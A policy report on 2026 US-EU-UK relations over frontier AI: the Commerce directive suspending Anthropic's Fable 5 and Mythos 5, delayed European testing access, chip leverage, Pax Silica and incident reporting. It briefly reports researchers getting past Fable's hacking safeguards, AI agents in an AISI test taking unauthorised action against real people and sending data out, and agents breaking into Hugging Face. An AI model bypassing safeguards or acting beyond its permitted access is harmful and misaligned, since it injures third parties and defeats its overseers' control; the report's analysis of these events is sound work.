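In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The 2024 agreement gave Britain no way to insist on access. The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the length of the interruption at 17 days.

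The quick reversal suggests that somebody in Washington valued the British tests, and there is no public evidence that the gap caused any harm. But Britain is the United States' closest technical partner, and it lost access when American officials were most worried about security. Officials would be at least as worried in an international crisis, when a lot could happen during a 17-day gap.

Cooperation on methods is therefore much more durable than cooperation on access. The US government can stop a company from sharing a new model, but it cannot take back a testing technique that British or European staff have already learned. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to rely less on early access and do more with its tools, such as Inspect, its open-source testing software, which is used by evaluators in several countries, including the United States.

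Britain is also strengthening its other partnerships. Two days after news of the American reversal, it renewed an agreement with Canada to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Governments usually prepare such agreements well in advance, so this was probably not a response to the dispute. The agreement would not have solved the problem, because Canada cannot give Britain access to an American company's unreleased model.

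## Who decides whether Europeans can test and use the strongest American models?

In 2026, a European public body could work with one of the most restricted American models only if the developer offered it, the US government allowed the offer, and the body could handle the model securely. A dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ran from April to September, tested all three conditions.

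### Britain's head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The company decided not to release the model to the public, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Most of the first partners were American, but Britain's AISI got early access.

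Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second exercise that no model had solved before, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Test results for such a model go out of date within weeks, so an agency that receives the model months late learns much less.

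On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU's AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not given the EU any access, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined an invitation to speak to members of the Parliament, citing short notice. Thirty members from six political groups then called for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was calmer, telling the committee that companies were already repairing their software successfully with weaker models.

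George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could also find and exploit flaws. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, but the offer was real, and ENISA had received two of its models by September.

### The offer to ENISA

Anthropic met Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May and invited ENISA into Project Glasswing, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "potential future access", and an ENISA source said nothing was confirmed, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Some reports treated the invitation as access when the news broke on 1 June.

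The EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. This is a delicate question for a security agency because if ENISA asks a model on an American company's computers to search a European power grid's software for flaws, the company could in principle learn about those flaws too.

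### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of vetted partners. The US government and AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

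Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

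A rule about nationality led Anthropic to shut down access worldwide because it could not tell which users were foreign. An account may show an email address and a payment card, but neither proves citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. For example, a Chicago company's sales tool might pass on a question from an employee in Warsaw without Anthropic knowing the employee exists.

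Peter Swire, a scholar of law and cybersecurity, thinks officials wanted this result. He told Scientific American that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". His reading is plausible because no federal statute sets out a procedure for recalling a dangerous AI model, and export law was a quick substitute.

### Using export law on a model that stays on its server

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for transactions that would otherwise not require one. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, says the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. The letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau,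 told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed this one and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

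Lawyers called the letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to every foreigner. As written, it covered a British AISI researcher as well as a Chinese intelligence officer.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported, because Fable's users send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back but never receive the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is considering a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

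An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the directive. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including whether the department had skipped a required public notice and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June. The withdrawal gave the customer most of what it wanted but left the limits of the department's power unclear.

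### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

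Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. After more testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including one of its own small, older models. It also said nobody had found a general way to defeat Fable's safeguards. In its view, applying the government's standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

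Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, including competitors' products, so others could repeat the comparison. The government has published much less. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If both accounts are right, officials may have given more weight to the possible damage than to the quality of the safeguards.

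There is a good argument for restricting foreign access. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep a foreign intelligence officer with a Fable account from using Mythos's full abilities, and Anthropic says perfect safeguards are probably impossible. But this argument mainly supports restricting Fable, and is a much weaker reason to keep Mythos from a vetted allied agency.

Some commentators suspected a different motive, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year and the administration had already retaliated. However, two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is evidence against this motive, since OpenAI was not in the same dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who blamed Anthropic's marketing. He wrote that if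 a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it.

Many cybersecurity experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions and assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June, and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers, who included executives from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, argued that the shutdown would slow down the people who repair software while attackers kept working. Their expertise makes the letter good evidence that defenders valued the models, but it does not show how much protection anyone lost in 18 days.

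### How access returned

Access to the models returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations approved that day as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until the government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day.

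By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the US government expanded early access to important models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

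The end of the controls did not give Europeans access to Mythos. Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners. On 1 July the Commission said that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some later accounts date the EU's access from June, including German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, which refers to an agreement negotiated early that month. The Commission's statement is better evidence, because the Commission knew whether its own agency could use the model.

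### September: one version behind

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came 101 days after news of the offer. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before the confirmation, but ENISA did not get that version.

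ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may use Anthropic's Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It can presumably look for flaws in European software, which would be valuable. But it received the model three months after Anthropic's American partners, so it could not influence the release.

AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release either. The Financial Times first reported this, and The Next Web's summary says that comparable American organisations got the model early. Anthropic gave no public explanation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports a Cabinet Office spokesperson's reply that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The spokesperson did not deny the report. British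 officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

### What each party controlled

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | US government | European bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Chose the partners, including AISI but no EU body | Had imposed no export controls on Mythos | AISI tested the model; the Commission could not yet demand access |
| 1 to 12 June | Offered ENISA access | Had still imposed no controls | ENISA and the Commission negotiated terms and secure handling |
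| 12 to 30 June | Shut both models down for everyone | Decided who could have access | Could not override the directive |
| July and August | Could widen access, but coordinated with Washington | Had lifted the controls but still discussed new Mythos partners | ENISA still had no access; the AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August |
| September | Gave ENISA Mythos 5 and kept 5.1 from AISI before release | Asked developers late in the month to delay AISI's access to new models | ENISA began testing |

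The directive was in force for only 18 of the 101 days that ENISA waited. The other 83 days are harder to explain. Anthropic may have hesitated, the EU may have been slow to arrange secure handling, or officials in Washington may have objected informally.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA could take on a powerful American model quickly, and Washington did not stop it, which suggests that Anthropic's choices explain part of the delay over Mythos 5. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than a model for the general public, and ENISA had had all summer to prepare by the time Astra came out.

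The AI Act may have given Anthropic a reason to settle. In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. But the Commission attributed the September result to "constructive engagement", and has not said whether its new powers or political pressure made a difference. The AI Office can demand access to a model on the European market, but it is doubtful whether that includes a model available only to selected partners elsewhere. If the June directive had still been in force, Anthropic would have faced a European fine for refusing access and criminal penalties in the United States for granting it, and as an American company it would almost certainly have obeyed Washington.

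Outsiders cannot always tell whether a company or the American government decided to withhold a model. When reports emerged in late September that AISI would not get new models, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The White House had requested the second refusal, but nobody has shown that it requested the first. Britain would need to know who made the decision before responding, since it can offer a reluctant company better terms or security but has to take up an American government policy with Washington.

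### Why an evaluator's record matters

When Anthropic announced Mythos, sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A company that calls its own product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so Anthropic's word was not enough. AISI could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same exercises, and its results gave other governments an independent reason to take the claim seriously.

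A good record also makes a company more willing to share its model, because it can expect useful findings and has some evidence that the testers will protect the model. The EU had less of a record. The AI Office's joint hacking tests in 2025 used only downloadable models, so they didn't show that it could protect a restricted one. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026) announced in July 2026 a new capacity for evaluating models, which should begin work in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

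However, experience does not guarantee safe handling. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Some AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. ENISA would have to decide whether to do the same if it wanted equally demanding tests, and it has much less practice in containing such tests.

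AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its record. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more refusals as Washington comes to see its lead in AI as a security asset. He considers any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

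AISI tested GPT-6 Astra around the time it was unable to test Mythos 5.1, so one refusal may not amount to a general policy. But OpenAI chose to submit GPT-6 Astra. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute dependent on such choices "has no teeth", The Next Web reports.

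## What leverage do the United States and Europe have over each other?

The United States has more leverage over Europe in AI than Europe has over the United States, and can use that leverage faster. American companies supply the leading models, most of Europe's commercial cloud computing and the designs of the best AI chips. The president can also restrict exports or threaten tariffs at short notice. Europe's leverage comes from its large market, the AI Act's fines and its very strong position in chipmaking equipment. Neither side can use its strongest measures without hurting itself.

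### What each side can withhold

Washington's control over chips extends well beyond the United States. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and chip designers everywhere rely on software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can control a product made abroad if its maker used American technology or software. A German company could therefore need an American licence to sell China a machine it made in Germany.

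Calcara and Meyers (2026) point out in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that each unilateral American restriction gives Europeans another reason to look for other suppliers. Chinese models are one alternative. The German Marshall Fund notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 can do, and American export controls cannot reach them.

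Europe's strongest asset is the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits onto chips. Nvidia's best chips could not be made without ASML and its German suppliers, which include Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Chipmakers also depend on research at IMEC in Belgium.

Europe would find it hard to use ASML's machines to put pressure on Washington. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to the factories that make Nvidia's chips, the machines already there would keep running, and a shortage would take years to build up. Withholding maintenance would work faster. But Europe needs the same chips, and the United States could retaliate by cutting off the supply of American parts for ASML's machines. By contrast, the June 2026 directive shut down two Anthropic models in an evening.

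Europe would also struggle to agree on such a step, because national governments issue export licences and the Commission cannot order them to refuse one. Calcara and Meyers conclude that Europe has leverage but finds it difficult to use collectively. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* likewise attributes Europe's weak bargaining position to the lack of a common chip policy.

In practice, ASML has mostly been a target of American pressure. Washington pushed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and the Biden administration reportedly considered using the Foreign Direct Product Rule if the Dutch did not tighten their controls further. Some European policymakers suspected the real aim was to help ASML's American competitors, which regularly received licences to sell to China. American officials could reply that a growing share of ASML's revenue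 came from China.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The rule was meant to stop buyers from smuggling chips to countries such as China and Russia, but it also put EU members in different tiers.

| Tier | EU members | Access to advanced AI chips |
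|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | The remaining 17, including Greece, Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states | Licences and limits on quantity |
| Countries of concern | None | Strict controls or refusal |

By default, a country in the middle tier could import about 50,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class through 2027. Small orders did not count towards this limit, and approved data centre operators could get more. The Commission's planned AI "gigafactories" are supposed to hold about 100,000 chips each, so a gigafactory in Poland, a middle-tier country, would have needed about twice Poland's default allowance. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models.

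The tiers did not follow military loyalty. Poland and the Baltic states, among Washington's most committed allies against Russia, were left out of the top tier. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Within that market, a company in Riga should be able to buy computing equipment on the same terms as one in Berlin.

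The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so the limits never stopped a shipment to Europe. Officials cited the burden on American companies and did not mention the rule's division of the EU.

### What replaced it

No other worldwide system replaced it. On the day of the withdrawal, the Commerce Department published guidance on the legal risks of using Chinese AI chips and on how sellers could spot buyers who might pass American chips on to China. Older controls on China stayed in force, and other countries' access to American chips came to depend more on individual deals.

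American policy then changed direction several times. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, reportedly in return for 15% of the revenue. In November, Trump said Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would be reserved for American companies. In December, he announced that China could buy the H200, which has about six times the processing performance of the H20, for a 25% fee.

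Calcara and Meyers see three competing purposes in these decisions: keeping technology from rivals, helping American industry, and gaining something to trade in negotiations. Europeans worry most about the third, because allies can plan around a strict security rule but not around one that Washington may give up in a deal with Beijing.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership, launched in December 2025, to make the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI less dependent on China. Britain was the only European country among the first signatories. Greece, Finland and Sweden joined separately, and the European Commission signed for the whole EU in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* also lists Germany, the Netherlands and Norway as participants that month.

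France was the loudest critic of Pax Silica. It called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it contradicted the EU's plans for technological independence, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Supporters replied that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips alone and would have more influence over the rules from inside.

The Commission confirmed to Euronews that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites the Euronews report. CEPA's *Pax Silica* criticises the partnership for vague commitments and unclear criteria for choosing members. Such vagueness weakens an alliance, but it also makes the French fear look exaggerated, because the declaration cannot force Europe to buy American chips or copy American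 export controls.

At the June summit in Washington, 35 countries also endorsed a statement on AI opportunity. Italy was one of them, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" but does not require any country to change its laws. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". The June directive was still in force that day. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a State Department representative said that protecting critical technology was compatible with American dominance in it.

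In November, the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU governments objected to its loose definitions, the American use of the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026). Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Britain was again the only European signatory, according to the list in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

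The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the declaration on AI supply chain security later that week, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Besides chips, the declaration covers areas such as ports, energy systems and digital platforms. But it contains no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China, so the dispute is about what Washington might later ask for under such broad headings.

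### Digital rules in the 2025 trade framework

In the summer of 2025, Trump threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August. The EU prepared countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports from 7 August, according to *US-EU trade framework* (2026). The two sides reached a deal before either measure took effect.

Under the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), most European goods face an American tariff of 15%, while the EU intends to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU also intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, an odd promise, since companies buy most of the chips. It also plans to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" to stop technology from leaking to rivals. Europe thus accepted a higher tariff than before and moved towards American policy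 on chips.

The EU conceded much less on digital rules. American negotiators wanted to treat them as trade barriers, and the disagreement helped delay the statement, according to a Financial Times report cited by Brussels Signal (2025). The final text promises to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but doesn't name the AI Act or the two laws Washington disliked most, the Digital Markets Act (on competition) and the Digital Services Act (on illegal content and other online risks). The EU's one specific concession was a promise not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks". The wording still lets American officials call any of these laws an "unjustified" barrier later.

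### Have tariff threats changed a rule on frontier models?

Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations within days of the joint statement, Euronews (2025) reported. He also threatened to restrict their access to American chips.

More threats followed in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, members of Congress asked for a trade investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump responded by announcing an investigation under Section 301, the US law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders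 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

On 25 November the administration proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under the same law, but for a different reason. The proposal followed an eight-month investigation into "excess manufacturing capacity", according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). The public can comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

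No public evidence shows that any of these threats changed a rule on frontier models. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change frontier developers' duties. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule, about a week after Trump announced the investigation over Google, and used them within weeks. American pressure may have contributed to the amendment's delay of the high-risk rules, but European companies and governments had also asked for the delay.

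A threat can also work without changing a law. Commission officials may hesitate to fine OpenAI, for example, if they expect that European carmakers would lose access to the American market as a result. Nobody outside the Commission can distinguish this hesitation from a new regulator's normal caution. The Google fine suggests that the Commission is willing to take the risk, at least when the law is older and the case is clearer.

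### How far behind is Europe in computing power?

Europe has about 4% of the world's AI computing power, according to Calcara and Meyers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers known to the group. Together, these figures suggest that the United States has almost twenty times as much AI computing power as Europe, though they may not cover the same machines.

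The Commission is trying to reduce this dependence with its Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026, which includes a second Chips Act to strengthen European chip supply. The first Chips Act had modest results. The EU wants 20% of the world chip market by 2030, but its auditors predicted in 2025 that it would reach only 11.7%.

The EU also plans up to seven AI gigafactories, large data centres where European companies could train and run models. It expects to decide in early 2027 which consortia will build them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). In November, Commission President von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year.

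Much of the European money would also go to American companies. If seven gigafactories each bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 apiece, the chips would cost $21 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the budget. Europe would control who uses the gigafactories' computers but would still need the US government's permission to buy the next generation of chips.

The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, compared with the $40 billion OpenAI had raised in a single round that spring. ASML provided €1.3 billion of Mistral's total. Mistral would also rely on US hardware for its planned data centre near Paris, which was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

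### Replacing Palantir

Europe has moved faster to replace American technology where doing so requires neither a frontier model nor a new chip factory. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, announced that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a system from the French firm ChapsVision. The agency had used Palantir since 2016 to search and connect large amounts of data. Germany's domestic intelligence service has also chosen a European supplier over Palantir, according to the German Marshall Fund.

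These decisions show that a government can change suppliers for a sensitive task if a European company offers a good enough alternative. They are weak evidence about frontier models, because Palantir's main product organises data and can run with models from different developers. Germany as a whole has not given up Palantir either, since police in several states were using its software in 2025.

### Are older chips an easier place to cooperate?

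Calcara and Meyers think the United States and Europe should start with "legacy" chips, the older, simpler kind found in cars, washing machines and medical devices. Both have large industries that make or use them, and both fear that subsidised Chinese factories will flood the market and drive out other producers. On AI, by contrast, Washington wants Europe to buy American technology, while Europe wants to depend on it less.

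The United States and the EU can cooperate on export controls when their interests match. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they agreed on a common list of goods to keep from Russia, including electronics and machine tools. They have never reached a similar agreement on China, which is a much larger trading partner and a subject of disagreement among EU governments.

But cooperation on older chips is only relatively easy. In 2025, after American pressure, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of such chips based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned of shortages. Europe thus bore much of the harm from a policy that Washington had encouraged. In its tariff proposal of November 2026, the United States accuses the EU of the same overcapacity that the two sides were supposed to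 fight together, which makes cooperation harder still.

Calcara and Meyers were also a little too pessimistic about AI. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU was not part of Pax Silica, but it joined two months later. Still, the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and falls far short of the strategic agreement on AI that they considered unattainable.

### Does Europe need full independence?

The German Marshall Fund argues that full technological sovereignty is neither achievable nor practical. It expects Europe to move its national security data to European systems in stages while businesses keep using American technology. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, also puts guaranteed access to foreign frontier models ahead of building a European model, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

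The figures on computing power support the view that Europe cannot become independent in frontier AI, at least for the next few years. It is less clear that Europe can do without independence, because its access to American models would depend on the US government. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI would not have protected a European customer from the June directive. Washington would have to promise not to cut off approved allies, and it would be most tempted to break that promise in an emergency.

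Europe could protect itself against suddenly losing access to American AI services for much less than the cost of a frontier model. A power company that keeps a downloadable model on its own computers, and has practised using it, can keep searching its software for flaws if the American service it uses becomes unavailable. The downloaded model would be weaker than the American one, but neither a developer nor a foreign government could switch it off.

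## What happens when a frontier AI incident crosses the Atlantic?

When a frontier model causes harm in Europe, much of the evidence will usually be on an American company's computers. European governments find out if the company reports the incident, if the US government passes on what it knows, or if the victim works it out. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom each have procedures for serious cyberattacks, but they have no joint procedure for AI incidents.

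OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently before it told the public. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic took their discovery of weaknesses in internet cryptography first to the US government, which then briefed Britain. It is not publicly known whether any EU body was also told early.

### From detection to public statement

Managing an incident involves six steps. Someone has to detect it and notify an authority. The people involved then need a shared assessment of what happened and how bad it is. Someone also has to establish who or what caused it, which is called attribution. Governments and companies then act to limit the harm and tell the public.

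| Step | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer, victim or CISA | Developer, victim or national response teams | Developer, victim or National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| Notification | State offices under state law; CISA and the FBI, often voluntarily | AI Office for models; national authorities for attacks on essential services | NCSC and industry regulators for attacks; AISI only by agreement |
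| Shared assessment | FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies, with CAISI on the model | National authorities through two EU networks, with the AI Office on the model | NCSC, with AISI on the model |
| Attribution | FBI and intelligence agencies | Each member state, sometimes followed by a joint EU statement | NCSC advises and ministers decide |
| Action | CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies; Commerce can restrict exports | National authorities protect networks; the AI Office can restrict or recall a model | Ministers coordinate the response but have no specific power to recall a model |
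| Public statement | White House or agencies | Commission and national governments | Ministers or NCSC |

The American division of labour comes from a directive that President Obama signed in 2016. The FBI investigates, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims, and the director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence. In Britain, the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, leads the technical response. Ministers meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee, if the attack is serious enough.

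The EU's plan, the Cyber Blueprint, is a non-binding recommendation that the Council adopted in June 2025. It covers incidents that are too large for one member state to handle or that seriously affect at least two. National response teams exchange technical details through one network. Senior officials from the national cyber crisis authorities meet in another, EU-CyCLONe, to assess the consequences and prepare decisions for ministers. ENISA runs the secretariat of both networks.

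The Commission takes part in EU-CyCLONe, the EU's cyber crisis network, when a large incident threatens essential services. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so officials could quickly pass a developer's incident report to the network, but the AI Act sets no deadline for doing so. Britain is not a member and depends on its own contacts with Washington, Brussels and EU member states.

Years of joint operations have built trust between European and American cyber specialists, which the German Marshall Fund described as "robust" even after the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the specialists also need information from AI developers. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. It considers no existing international institution well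 suited to managing a global AI crisis.

### How long a developer has to report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines, so the Code of Practice sets them for its signatories.

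| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
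| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US federal government | Voluntary reporting | None |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty for frontier models | None |

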